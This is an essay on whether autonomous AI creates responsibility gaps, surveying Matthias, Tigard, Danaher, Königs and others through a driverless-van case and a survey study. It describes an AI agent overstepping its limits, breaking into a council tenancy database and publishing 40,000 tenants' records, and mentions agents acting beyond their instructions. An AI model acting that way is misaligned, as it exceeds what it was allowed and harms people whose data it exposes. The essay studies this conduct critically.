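# Should autonomous AI be held back when no one can be held responsible for the harm it does?

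## What is the dilemma?

A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have debated whether autonomous machines create such gaps and, if so, what engineers, firms and governments should do about them. The debate draws on the philosophy of blame and on accident law. It is sharpest in medicine and war, where many people think it is wrong to act unless someone can be held responsible for the result.

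In a hypothetical case, a bakery leases a driverless van to deliver bread before dawn. The van's software keeps learning on its route, and over its first autumn it comes to classify low, dark shapes at one corner as heaps of wet leaves that it can safely drive over. One November morning, the van fails to brake for a man kneeling at that corner to look for his keys, and it kills him. Investigators find that the manufacturer tested the van for longer than the regulations required, that the bakery serviced it on time and used it only as the manual allowed, and that no test in common use would have exposed the mistake. Since everyone took ordinary care, there may be no person who is responsible for the man's death.

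The van is an autonomous system, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. A lift that chooses which floor to wait on has a little. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as browsers, code and accounts, and it may have a good deal. Autonomy alone does not make either of them a moral agent. The manufacturer is the van's developer and the bakery is its deployer, the party that puts it to use, though one firm can be both.

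### What responsibility requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, which are each necessary and together sufficient. In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an essay on medical AI, Giubilini (2025) says that a responsible person had the power to influence the outcome and knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, what was relevant to it. A manufacturer that had never tested its van in the dark could not plead ignorance of how it behaves in the dark, because it could reasonably be expected to know.

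Causing a harm is therefore not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their moral responsibility for it is in doubt. The manager who sent out the bakery's van is in a similar position, except that the manager knew vans sometimes hit people. One of the main disputes is over how much that general knowledge matters.

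"Responsible" also has several senses, and a case from the British philosopher Bernard Williams distinguishes them. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams wrote that people feel sorry for the driver, yet "there is something special about his relation to the happening" (quoted in Voyiakis). A bystander who saw the accident does not have that relation to it.

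The driver is not blameworthy, meaning that he does not deserve blame for the harm, because he was not at fault. He may still be answerable, meaning that he owes others an explanation or an apology. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that he is, because a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. In an example of Kiener's that Giubilini retells, someone opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it. That person had no obligation to guard against breaking vases, so they do not owe anyone an explanation or an apology.

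Kiener's view is a minority one. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. He explicitly denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the driver neither endorses any reason for hitting a child nor has grounds to drive differently in future. Kiener replies that a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck and nothing to do with him would wrong the family a second time. That seems right about how the driver ought to behave, but it is less clear that this duty should be called responsibility, and Kiener himself presents his account as the best explanation of the case, not as a conclusive argument. He has since written a book about the puzzle (Kiener 2025). As Giubilini describes it, the puzzle is that three claims all sound true but cannot all be true: the driver is not responsible, he owes an apology, and people owe apologies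 only for what they are responsible for.

Accountability concerns what others may require of a person. On Shoemaker's scheme, as Giubilini reports it, accountable people have to explain themselves, or accept blame, disapproval or legal consequences, for breaking the norms that define a relationship. Giubilini counts the lorry driver as accountable to the family in the milder way, meaning that they may demand to hear from him but that punishing him would be out of place.

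Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it need not follow moral fault. Under a rule of negligence, people are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability applies however careful they were. Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (2003) uses both rules for the same accident. The holder of a vehicle must compensate anyone injured in its operation, even if the holder was careful, unless the cause was force majeure. The driver is exempt if not at fault. So if Williams's lorry belonged to a German haulage firm, the firm would have to pay and the driver would not, but this would not show who deserved blame. The Act also covers vehicles in autonomous operation and doubles their ceiling on compensation for death and injury from five to ten million euros. On a German road, the dead man's family could claim compensation from the vehicle's holder.

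### From Matthias to Tigard

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines, for which people assign responsibility according to who has control. A manual specifies what a device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for what follows. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

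A machine that learns upsets this arrangement, because some of what it does comes neither from its original program nor from the operator's commands. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was. If the rover falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the rover gathered after landing. In his other examples, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. A lung cancer detection program, designed to almost never miss a case, wrongly reports cancer in healthy people. A robot dog that adjusts its gait to save battery power starts galloping and injures a small child.

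In his account, programmers lost control gradually. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct every line, and the rules in an old-fashioned expert system can still be inspected. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its maker can only probe with test inputs. Makers give up more control when a system continues reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, on the job, as the bakery's van does. The system has to make mistakes in order to improve, and its maker has to permit them. But the argument also applies to a network that stops changing on the day of sale, because its maker already cannot read what it has learned.

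Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, "which is not a realistic option", or face a responsibility gap. He thought stopping was unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify, and most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. He also did not expect human supervision to help much. A pathologist could check every diagnosis made by the cancer program in his example, but the program is meant for places that have no pathologist, and nobody can follow sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building in real time. He called on moral practice and legislation to address the gap, but did not say how.

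Matthias's examples do not all support him equally. The loss of the rover wrongs nobody, and Matthias himself says of a similar accident with a remotely controlled vehicle that society shares the cost. Kiener points out that a responsibility gap exists only where someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. The movements of the planets leave no gap, for example, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. The cancer program is a weak example for a different reason. Its makers knew that it would raise false alarms and chose these over missed cancers, so the false alarms seem to be the accepted result of a decision that particular people made. The example of the child and the robot dog comes closest to a real gap.

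Matthias anticipated the reply that makers can at least know how often their machines go wrong. He answered that a figure such as 97% of lifts running close to their best does not rule out a particular error, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. He dismissed the reply too quickly, because a firm that knows its error rate knows roughly how many people it will harm, even if it cannot know which ones. It is an open question whether the knowledge condition for responsibility requires more.

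In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) presents the dilemma as a choice for the people who want to build these systems. He starts from the common belief that medical practice, war and other high-stakes undertakings are permissible only where people can locate moral responsibility. Robert Sparrow based his 2007 case against autonomous weapons on the same belief. Tigard adds Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach's prediction that "artificial moral agents" are bound to arrive, meaning machines whose behaviour responds to moral considerations although they are neither conscious nor full moral agents. If both claims hold, developers must scale back deployment or, failing that, keep people overseeing the machines. Otherwise, society must change its moral and legal norms quickly and substantially so that someone is responsible for "potentially avoidable harms".

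Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. High-stakes action is permissible only if someone is responsible for the harm it may do.
2. Autonomous systems cause harms for which, under present norms, no one is responsible.
3. So either people must reduce the autonomy or the use of these systems, or they must change the norms of responsibility.

Strictly, the first two steps imply that using such systems in high-stakes work is wrong as things stand. The choice in the last step is between ways of correcting that. Someone could also reject the argument, either by finding a responsible person in the cases that seem to lack one or by denying that every high-stakes practice needs one. Accepting that no one is responsible would mean giving up the requirement in step 1.

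The argument also works only if "responsible" means the same thing throughout. If it means "liable", the German statute already makes step 2 false for the van. If it means "blameworthy", step 2 is plausible, but step 1 would then seem to rule out lorry driving, since lorry drivers sometimes kill people without being at fault, and hardly anyone thinks lorry driving is impermissible. If it means "answerable", which falls between the two, the result depends on whether Kiener or Shoemaker is right about the driver.

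Scaling back and keeping oversight are separate remedies, although Tigard groups them together. Scaling back means the bakery hires a driver, or the manufacturer sells a van that does not learn. This prevents harm by preventing the activity, so the benefits of the activity are lost too. Oversight keeps the van on the road and adds a person, who is either "in the loop" and must approve each action, or "on the loop" and watches and can intervene. The hope is that this person will have the control and knowledge that everyone else lacked, but Matthias's sixteen lifts are a reason to doubt it.

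Moral norms can also change without the law changing, and vice versa. Moral norms would change if people came to think that a manufacturer owes the family an answer even when it did nothing wrong, and the law would change if a parliament made the manufacturer pay. A parliament can do that in one session, but nobody can legislate whom people resent or expect to apologise. If only one of these changes happens, the family could get the cost of the funeral from an insurer and never hear from anyone, or get a sincere apology and no money.

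Tigard sets out the dilemma to weaken the case for scaling back autonomous AI. He tries to show that the alternative is workable, and most of his paper explains how people might hold the machines themselves responsible.

### Two meanings of "avoidable"

Tigard's phrase "potentially avoidable harms" is ambiguous. A harm may be avoidable because more care in building or using the system would have prevented it, or only because nobody had to deploy the system. The man at the corner would have lived if the bakery had left its van in the garage, but by the terms of the case no reasonable amount of extra care would have saved him.

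Lawyers have faced the same ambiguity. When the German Act divides the damage from a collision among the vehicles' holders, it treats an event as unavoidable only if holder and driver "have observed all due diligence" and the vehicle had no defect or malfunction. Apart from the vehicle's condition, the test depends only on the care taken, not on whether the journey was worth making.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a side effect is "unavoidable" if a different product design could have prevented it. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of being vaccinated as an infant, and her parents sued over the vaccine's design. A federal statute shielded manufacturers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority,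 reasoned that a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient could always have avoided the side effect, so nothing would count as unavoidable unless courts took the design as given. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design could have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia objected that no one could say how much extra cost counts as compromising.

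The judges disagreed about one statute, but their disagreement also applies to the van. If we treat both the van's design and the decision to deploy it as fixed, the death was unavoidable. If the design could have been different, the answer depends on whether a van that learned less, or drove more slowly past dark shapes, would still have been worth having. If the decision to deploy could also have been different, every harm the van does is avoidable.

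This matters because harms that more care would have prevented give little reason to change anyone's norms. Somebody failed to take that care and could have known better, so ordinary blame and the law of negligence apply, though the person may be hard to find. The dilemma is serious because some harms could have been prevented only by not deploying the AI. People are not always obliged to avoid such harms, even though scaling back is tempting as the only remedy certain to work. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American accident law, in its section on the *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm*, describes "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its leading example is the Pasteur vaccine for rabies, which not uncommonly does serious damage to the people who receive it. Selling the vaccine is still fully justified, because untreated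 rabies kills. Whether the bakery is also justified in using its van depends on what the deliveries are worth and how many people a human driver would have hit on the same round.

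## Can AI cause harm for which no one is responsible?

The dilemma arises only if an autonomous system can do harm for which no person is responsible. Philosophers who believe this can happen usually argue by elimination. They list everyone who might be responsible and try to show that each fails the control or knowledge condition. An AI agent is a good test of this argument because more people might be responsible for the harm it does than for harm done by the bakery's van.

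Suppose a housing charity wants to know how rents vary across a county. On a Friday evening, one of its researchers tells an AI agent to gather whatever public data it can find and put the results in an online folder that anyone can open. One council publishes nothing about its rents. The agent finds a flaw in the login page of that council's tenancy database, gets in, and copies 40,000 records, including names and addresses, into the folder. Strangers download them over the weekend. One tenant had moved to the county to hide from a violent former husband, and she now has to move again.

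### Ruling out the candidates

The researcher, who is the user, asked for public data, did not know the database had a flaw, and was at home when the agent found it, so she seems to lack both knowledge and control. The charity, as deployer, chose a widely used product and followed the instructions. It could have refused to use the agent, but it could not inspect the model and had no particular reason to expect a break-in.

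The developer's engineers knew far more, yet none of them wrote an instruction to break into anything. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) describes how Sparrow and Heather Roff, another critic of autonomous weapons, excuse people in this position. Sparrow argues that a system that learns from its surroundings comes to make decisions that reflect its experience as much as its programming, so its designers can neither control nor predict them. Roff accepts that programmers have a duty of care and may be partly responsible if they neglect it, but she thinks that responsibility for the wrongful act itself would require some knowledge that it was going to happen.

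*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of control that engineers lose. Engineers have causal control when they control what a system can do, such as whether a car can overtake, and epistemic control when they understand how the system will use that ability. Engineers of conventional machines have plenty of both, because if the first vehicle of a type passes its tests, the thousandth will behave in the same way. Vehicles that keep learning in use come to behave differently from one another and from the one the engineers tested. The charity's agent raises a similar difficulty even if it learns nothing while in use. Its engineers gave it the ability to read web pages and to write and run code, but they did not know that it would combine these abilities to get past a login.

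The developer's managers approved the release and decided how much testing to pay for. They resemble the commander in the debate over autonomous weapons. Sparrow and Roff also excuse the commander, because they think a commander's orders influence the machine generally but don't determine which targets it selects. Similarly, nobody at the developer decided that the agent should enter this database.

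The remaining candidate is the agent itself. Sparrow denies that a machine can be responsible unless it has inner states as complex as a person's and can express them in ways that make moral demands on people. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue more simply that there is no point in holding something responsible if people's reactions cannot affect it, and that such reactions cannot affect any present machine.

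An argument by elimination must consider every candidate and judge each by the right standard. This one leaves out the council, whose login page had the flaw, so let us add that the council had paid for a professional security check that spring. The standard is a bigger worry, because each candidate was cleared for not controlling or foreseeing this particular intrusion, and it is doubtful that responsibility requires so much.

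### Responsibility for the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people can be responsible for an event they set in motion even if they no longer control it. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, weighed that risk against the wish to drive, and drove anyway. They think this is enough to make the driver responsible. Similarly, they say, an army officer who arms a child soldier is responsible for the civilians the child kills. People who use autonomous systems also know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen, though not when or where. Lauwaert and Oimann regard the user as the most obvious culprit, who in our example would be the charity's researcher.

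In both of their analogies, however, the person does something wrong before any harm occurs. Arming a child is wrong whatever the child goes on to do, and someone who is prone to seizures should not drive. By contrast, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes a sober driver who has an accident without negligence, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, and says that she is not to blame. Yet she too knew when she set off that cars sometimes hit cyclists. So someone who knowingly takes a risk is to blame for the harm only if they should not have taken the risk, or should have taken it with more care.

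Lauwaert and Oimann's view is much more plausible if "responsible" means answerable. It is fair to ask the researcher, the charity and the developer why they each thought the risk was worth running. Lauwaert and Oimann also claim less than their examples might suggest, only that a lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap. They accept that there may be a gap where nobody could foresee the consequences.

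Johannes Himmelreich (2019) keeps the control condition and argues that someone meets it. As Oimann and Tollon summarise his argument, a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of it. This applies well to the developer's managers, who could not choose which databases the agent would enter but could have kept it out of all of them by withholding it. Similarly, we would not excuse someone who drops roof tiles into a busy street without looking just because they did not control which passer-by they hit.

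I think this refutes the claim that the managers had no control. But the person who dropped the roof tiles is to blame because doing so was reckless, and the managers' control over the risk does not settle whether releasing the agent was reckless too. It may have been quite reasonable. Their control also makes them answerable for the general decision to release such agents, whereas the tenant may want someone to answer for what happened to her.

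In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that AI creates no responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale AI back and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. People have several ways of holding one another responsible, and he thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new machines.

Oimann and Tollon use this disagreement to explain why the debate has made so little progress since 2004. Sparrow, Roff and Himmelreich assume that whether a person is responsible depends on facts about them, such as whether they had control, and that other people should respond accordingly. Tigard follows the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility depends instead on practices such as resenting people. Oimann and Tollon examined seven writers and found none who combined Strawson's view with a belief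 in responsibility gaps.

One worry about Strawson's view is that small children would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Its defenders usually answer that a response has to be fitting as well as common. But then the engineers can say that blame does not fit people who took every reasonable care, so the original problem remains. Flexible practices may well give the tenant someone to question, but they will give her someone to blame only if it can be fitting to blame careful people, and the fact that our practices are flexible does not show that it can.

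### Is control what is missing?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that when a machine does harm, either it was an accident and nobody is to blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame. Their 2024 paper distinguishes a system's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame even though they were not there, just as someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for the crash that follows.

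Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue in their 2024 paper that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but there is no human anyone can blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that blame cannot be both fitting and impossible.

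This argument depends heavily on how a gap is defined. Kiener defines it as an unmet need for someone to be responsible, and on that definition the contradiction disappears. A village can need a doctor even when none is available. Similarly, someone who says that there ought to be a person to blame for the exposed records may mean only that it is bad that there is none, which could be false but is not incoherent.

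Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain more persuasively why people are so quick to see responsibility gaps. If the researcher had broken into the database herself, she would be guilty of a serious wrong, so it seems that someone must be guilty when the agent does it. They call this the anthropomorphic mistake, and they suggest comparing machines with young children, whom nobody blames either. But when a young child does damage, people ask whether the adults who were supposed to be watching are responsible, so the comparison also gives the tenant a reason to ask whether the developer is responsible.

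In their view, the machine lacks control. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and an agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They measure this by risk, so an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. A drunk driver, unlike a sober one, has a control gap. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person may still pose too much risk.

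Enablers have a duty to close control gaps. They can give the system or its operators more control, or make the system less dangerous with technical barriers and limits on where it may operate. If the charity's agent was at all likely to break into things, it had a control gap. Its developer could have trained it to stay out of anything that required a login, or blocked it from submitting anything to a login page.

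This advice is useful to people who build such systems, but it does not remove the original problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap "will be due to a failure on the part of its enablers", who are in principle to blame for it. But they also hold that people are blameworthy only if they knew, or should have known, that they were doing something wrong. If a system were more dangerous than anyone could have discovered, no enabler would be to blame for its control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably call the resulting harm an accident, and Sparrow would call it a responsibility gap. The two sides would then agree that nobody deserves blame and disagree only about whether that matters.

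Veluwenkamp has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that philosophers replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, control misalignment and the epistemic responsibility gap. In an epistemic responsibility gap, people cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

### Many hands

Not knowing whom to blame is a much older problem than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in 1980. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.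 By contrast, in a true responsibility gap, even the most thorough investigation would find no one responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies can cause harm for which no one is to blame, even without learning machines. Autonomy seems to add a further problem. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, explain that no individual or group has the knowledge and control of the machine's decisions needed to be responsible for them.

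This suggests testing whether the people involved could have prevented the harm by pooling everything they knew and could do. Suppose one of the developer's testers had once seen the agent guess a password, and a colleague in sales knew that charities were sending it to council websites. Together they knew enough to prevent the break-in, so the failure was organisational. If nobody had any of the relevant knowledge, pooling would not have helped, and the agent's autonomy is part of the problem.

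Even when an AI system is acting autonomously, an accident can involve ordinary failings by several parties. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Bo reports in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that US investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, which had programmed the system.

Kiener thinks AI leads to too much responsibility rather than too little. He extends what he says about the lorry driver to everyone who contributed to a harm they were obliged to guard against, and he thinks each of them owes no less because others contributed too. In one of his examples, an engineer's software makes a car speed up when its sensors register a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car's owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. Kiener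 holds both the engineer and the owner answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger obligation to answer than the other. He also includes the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants involved in real systems.

The tenant could then demand an explanation from dozens of people. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, since calling all of them to account is impracticable and picking out a few is unjust. A critic may add that nobody is to blame even after dozens of explanations. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way to make one another answer, it is unclear why they would also need blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. Critics who think the tenant is still missing something therefore need to explain what it is.

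### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that philosophers have treated four different gaps as one. In the culpability gap, which Matthias described, nobody is blameworthy because the system's unpredictability gives everyone a legitimate excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did and why. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. This is close to a failure of answerability, though here people may be willing to answer but unable to.

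A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Officials who once decided cases face to face now depend on programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain why their software had made mistakes about welfare benefits. If the council, rather than the charity, had sent out the agent, the tenant might have faced this gap.

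The active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duties to prevent future harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil them. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that her job is to make products more convenient, and that their effects on users' privacy are someone else's concern.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open because they have different causes. Suppose the developer publishes a complete log of what the agent did. The tenant can now learn how a stranger got her address, which helps with moral accountability, but she may also learn that nobody was at fault. If a court orders the developer to pay for her move, she gets her money but perhaps no explanation, and the engineers may treat the payment as a cost of doing business. If the developer finds a careless tester and dismisses him, there is a culprit, but his colleagues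 may still think that safety was his job and not theirs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical tool or law will be enough. The gaps are connected, though. People who expect to have to explain themselves tend to take more care, so better moral accountability should also improve active responsibility.

Of the four gaps, the culpability gap best matches the claim that no one is responsible. In an active responsibility gap, by contrast, people do not fulfil their duties, which is normally a reason to blame them. The technology manager, for example, could and should have learned that privacy was her concern.

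### What the developer knew

Whether the charity's agent leaves a culpability gap depends largely on what its developer knew. In the easiest version, the engineers saw the agent get round a login during testing and reported it, but the managers released it without adding a block. The managers are blameworthy, even though they did not know which database the agent would enter. Nobody warned the researcher, so she is not blameworthy.

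Now suppose that nobody saw this behaviour because nobody tested the agent on pages that require a login. Like a manufacturer that never tested its van in the dark, the developer cannot plead ignorance. Porter and colleagues say that people are still open to blame if they take too little care to find out whether they will do harm. It may take an inquiry to establish whether the fault lies with the people who designed the tests or with the manager who cut their budget, but that is a problem of many hands rather than a responsibility gap.

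In a harder version, the developer tested the agent on thousands of locked pages and never saw an intrusion. The developer knew only that the agent did something outside its instructions about once in a million tasks. The developer blocked every kind of misbehaviour it could think of and published that rate, which the charity read. Everyone then knew there was some risk, and whether anyone is to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a week, it will overstep about ten times, and the managers need to have considered how bad those ten occasions could be. If they did, and the benefits justified the risk, they have to answer for the decision but nobody is at fault.

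Finally, the agent might do a kind of thing that no one in the field had seen or described, and that no test then in use would have revealed. Porter's (2021) thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, is about such harms. The developer could say that it had no way to foresee the harm, but this excuse does not last long, because after the first case every other developer has been warned. After the incidents of 2026, in which real agents got into systems without permission, no developer can say that a break-in was unthinkable. And a developer who knows that its agent may do things nobody has thought of is already taking a risk, even if it cannot describe what might happen. So here too, responsibility depends on whether it was reasonable to release the agent.

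In the remaining cases, people had good reason to release the system, took reasonable care in building and using it, and could have prevented the harm only by not deploying it. If Kiener is right about answerability, many people are answerable for such a harm, but no one is blameworthy.

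## Is it wrong to use a system when no one can be blamed for its harms?

The first step of the dilemma implies that it is wrong to use a system in high-stakes work if it may do harm for which no one is to blame. Most writers on responsibility gaps assume that a gap is bad. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks them to explain why.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that there is no need to explain why a responsibility gap is bad, because it is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. Kiener's definition of a gap as an unmet need also makes it bad by definition. But something can be bad by definition without being bad enough to rule out whatever causes it. Side effects are unwelcome by definition, yet doctors still prescribe medicines that have them.

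A ban therefore needs a further reason, and four are serious candidates. People might stop taking care if no one could blame them. Victims who want to see someone punished might turn on innocent people or lose faith in the law. Victims might never get the answer they deserve. And it may be wrong to expose anyone to serious harm unless some person is responsible for the decision to do so.

### Would people stop taking care?

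Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people will have less reason to avoid bad conduct if they can legitimately escape blame for it. If they are right, a responsibility gap leads to more deaths, because engineers who expect no blame will test less.

Königs answers that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Nobody would excuse an engineer who released an autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong. It is therefore still just to blame careless people, punish them and make them pay compensation, and they have as much reason to take care as before.

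Champagne thinks this reply overlooks the effect of autonomy. He argues that a truly autonomous robot's actions have no causal connection with the people who built it, so even "a company run by saints" would have no influence on its behaviour after release. Any pressure on developers must therefore come before release. But Champagne means an autonomy like free will, which the systems in this debate do not have. If the developer of the charity's agent had trained it to avoid login pages, it would have broken into fewer databases. The developer's training choices were therefore causally connected to the break-ins, even though this connection would not have let the developer predict any particular one.

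Champagne has a stronger point when he asks how anyone would prove carelessness. After a crash, investigators usually start from the failure and work back to somebody's mistake. If a learning system's failure reveals little about how carefully people built it, some careless firms will seem merely unlucky. Königs admits that the technology is so new that it is hard to tell how much effort an engineer owes, and that people will sometimes get more or less blame than they deserve. Firms that expect to get away with carelessness will take less care. This is a good reason to make firms keep test records and submit to inspections before release, but a weaker reason for a ban, since the careless firm is still to blame even if it is hard to catch.

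Blaming a firm for carelessness also gives it no incentive to take more than reasonable care or to send out fewer vans. Königs points out that it may be fair to make people pay for harm even if they are blameless, and such a rule might provide that incentive.

### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2016) observes that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish. As robots take on more work, they will cause more of the harm, even if each task becomes safer. Adapting Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments, he argues that often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment. People will then want to punish someone when no one deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap.

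He cites evidence that the wish to punish is deep-seated. All known human societies punish, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. Psychologists have also found that people who say they favour deterrence tend in practice to punish according to how blameworthy the offender was.

Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only for harm they cause intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so a retribution gap can exist where there is no culpability gap. If the van's manufacturer had carelessly left out one test, the family could rightly blame it and a court could make it pay, but on Danaher's view nobody would deserve to suffer for it. Large teams make the retribution gap worse, because each engineer's share of the blame may be far too small to match the seriousness of a death.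 Danaher thinks a lack of compensation is easier to fix, since strict liability or an insurance fund can provide the money.

Danaher expects three consequences, one of which is scapegoating. Courts might stretch the idea of gross negligence to reach programmers who did nothing seriously wrong. In 1945, an American military commission similarly held the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita responsible for his troops' crimes, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Manufacturers might also steer blame towards their machines. Danaher cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. A cynical manufacturer could therefore build robots that don't explain their actions, so that people blame the robots more.

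People may also lose trust in courts that never find a culprit, and some may take the law into their own hands. Danaher sees an opportunity as well for those who think punishment should aim to reduce harm, since the public may become more willing to listen to them.

He does not conclude that robots should be held back, and he warns that too strict a standard for manufacturers could delay or block cars that would reduce road deaths. He also accepts that a strict believer in retribution has no grounds for complaint, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Königs adds that it would be odd to wish for more blameworthiness just so that people could satisfy their desire to blame.

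The remaining danger, to innocent people and to the courts, comes from public anger. Courts already have to protect defendants from such anger after ordinary accidents. This danger would support a ban only if the anger were so strong and fixed that courts could not withstand it.

### Whom people hold responsible

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, studied how people in the United States, Japan and Germany assign responsibility when a machine commits a war crime. They recruited 398 people through online work platforms and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany).

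Kneer and Christen had participants read a story, adapted from one of Sparrow's, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Each participant was randomly assigned a version in which the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions." Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general each were, both causally and morally.

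Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in the human-pilot and AI versions. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Yet the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from it in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible, but these participants did not.

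Participants held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI instead of a human pilot. The difference was between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations, depending on the country. They still held him less responsible than they held a human pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions in any country. When a machine replaced the pilot, participants seem to have shifted some of the responsibility to the general and assigned much of the rest to the machine.

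This fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to blame, but it does not confirm all of it. Participants answered questions about responsibility but did not have to decide whether to punish anyone or how severely. With roughly 50 people for each version in each country, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the averages. A deliberate massacre is very different from a van that mistakes a man for leaves, and participants may have thought the general was careless to send a machine capable of a massacre. If so, their answers do not show whether people would blame someone they knew had been careful. Kneer and Christen call for studies with other scenarios and a wider range of cultures, and they note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people judge machines less harshly than humans.

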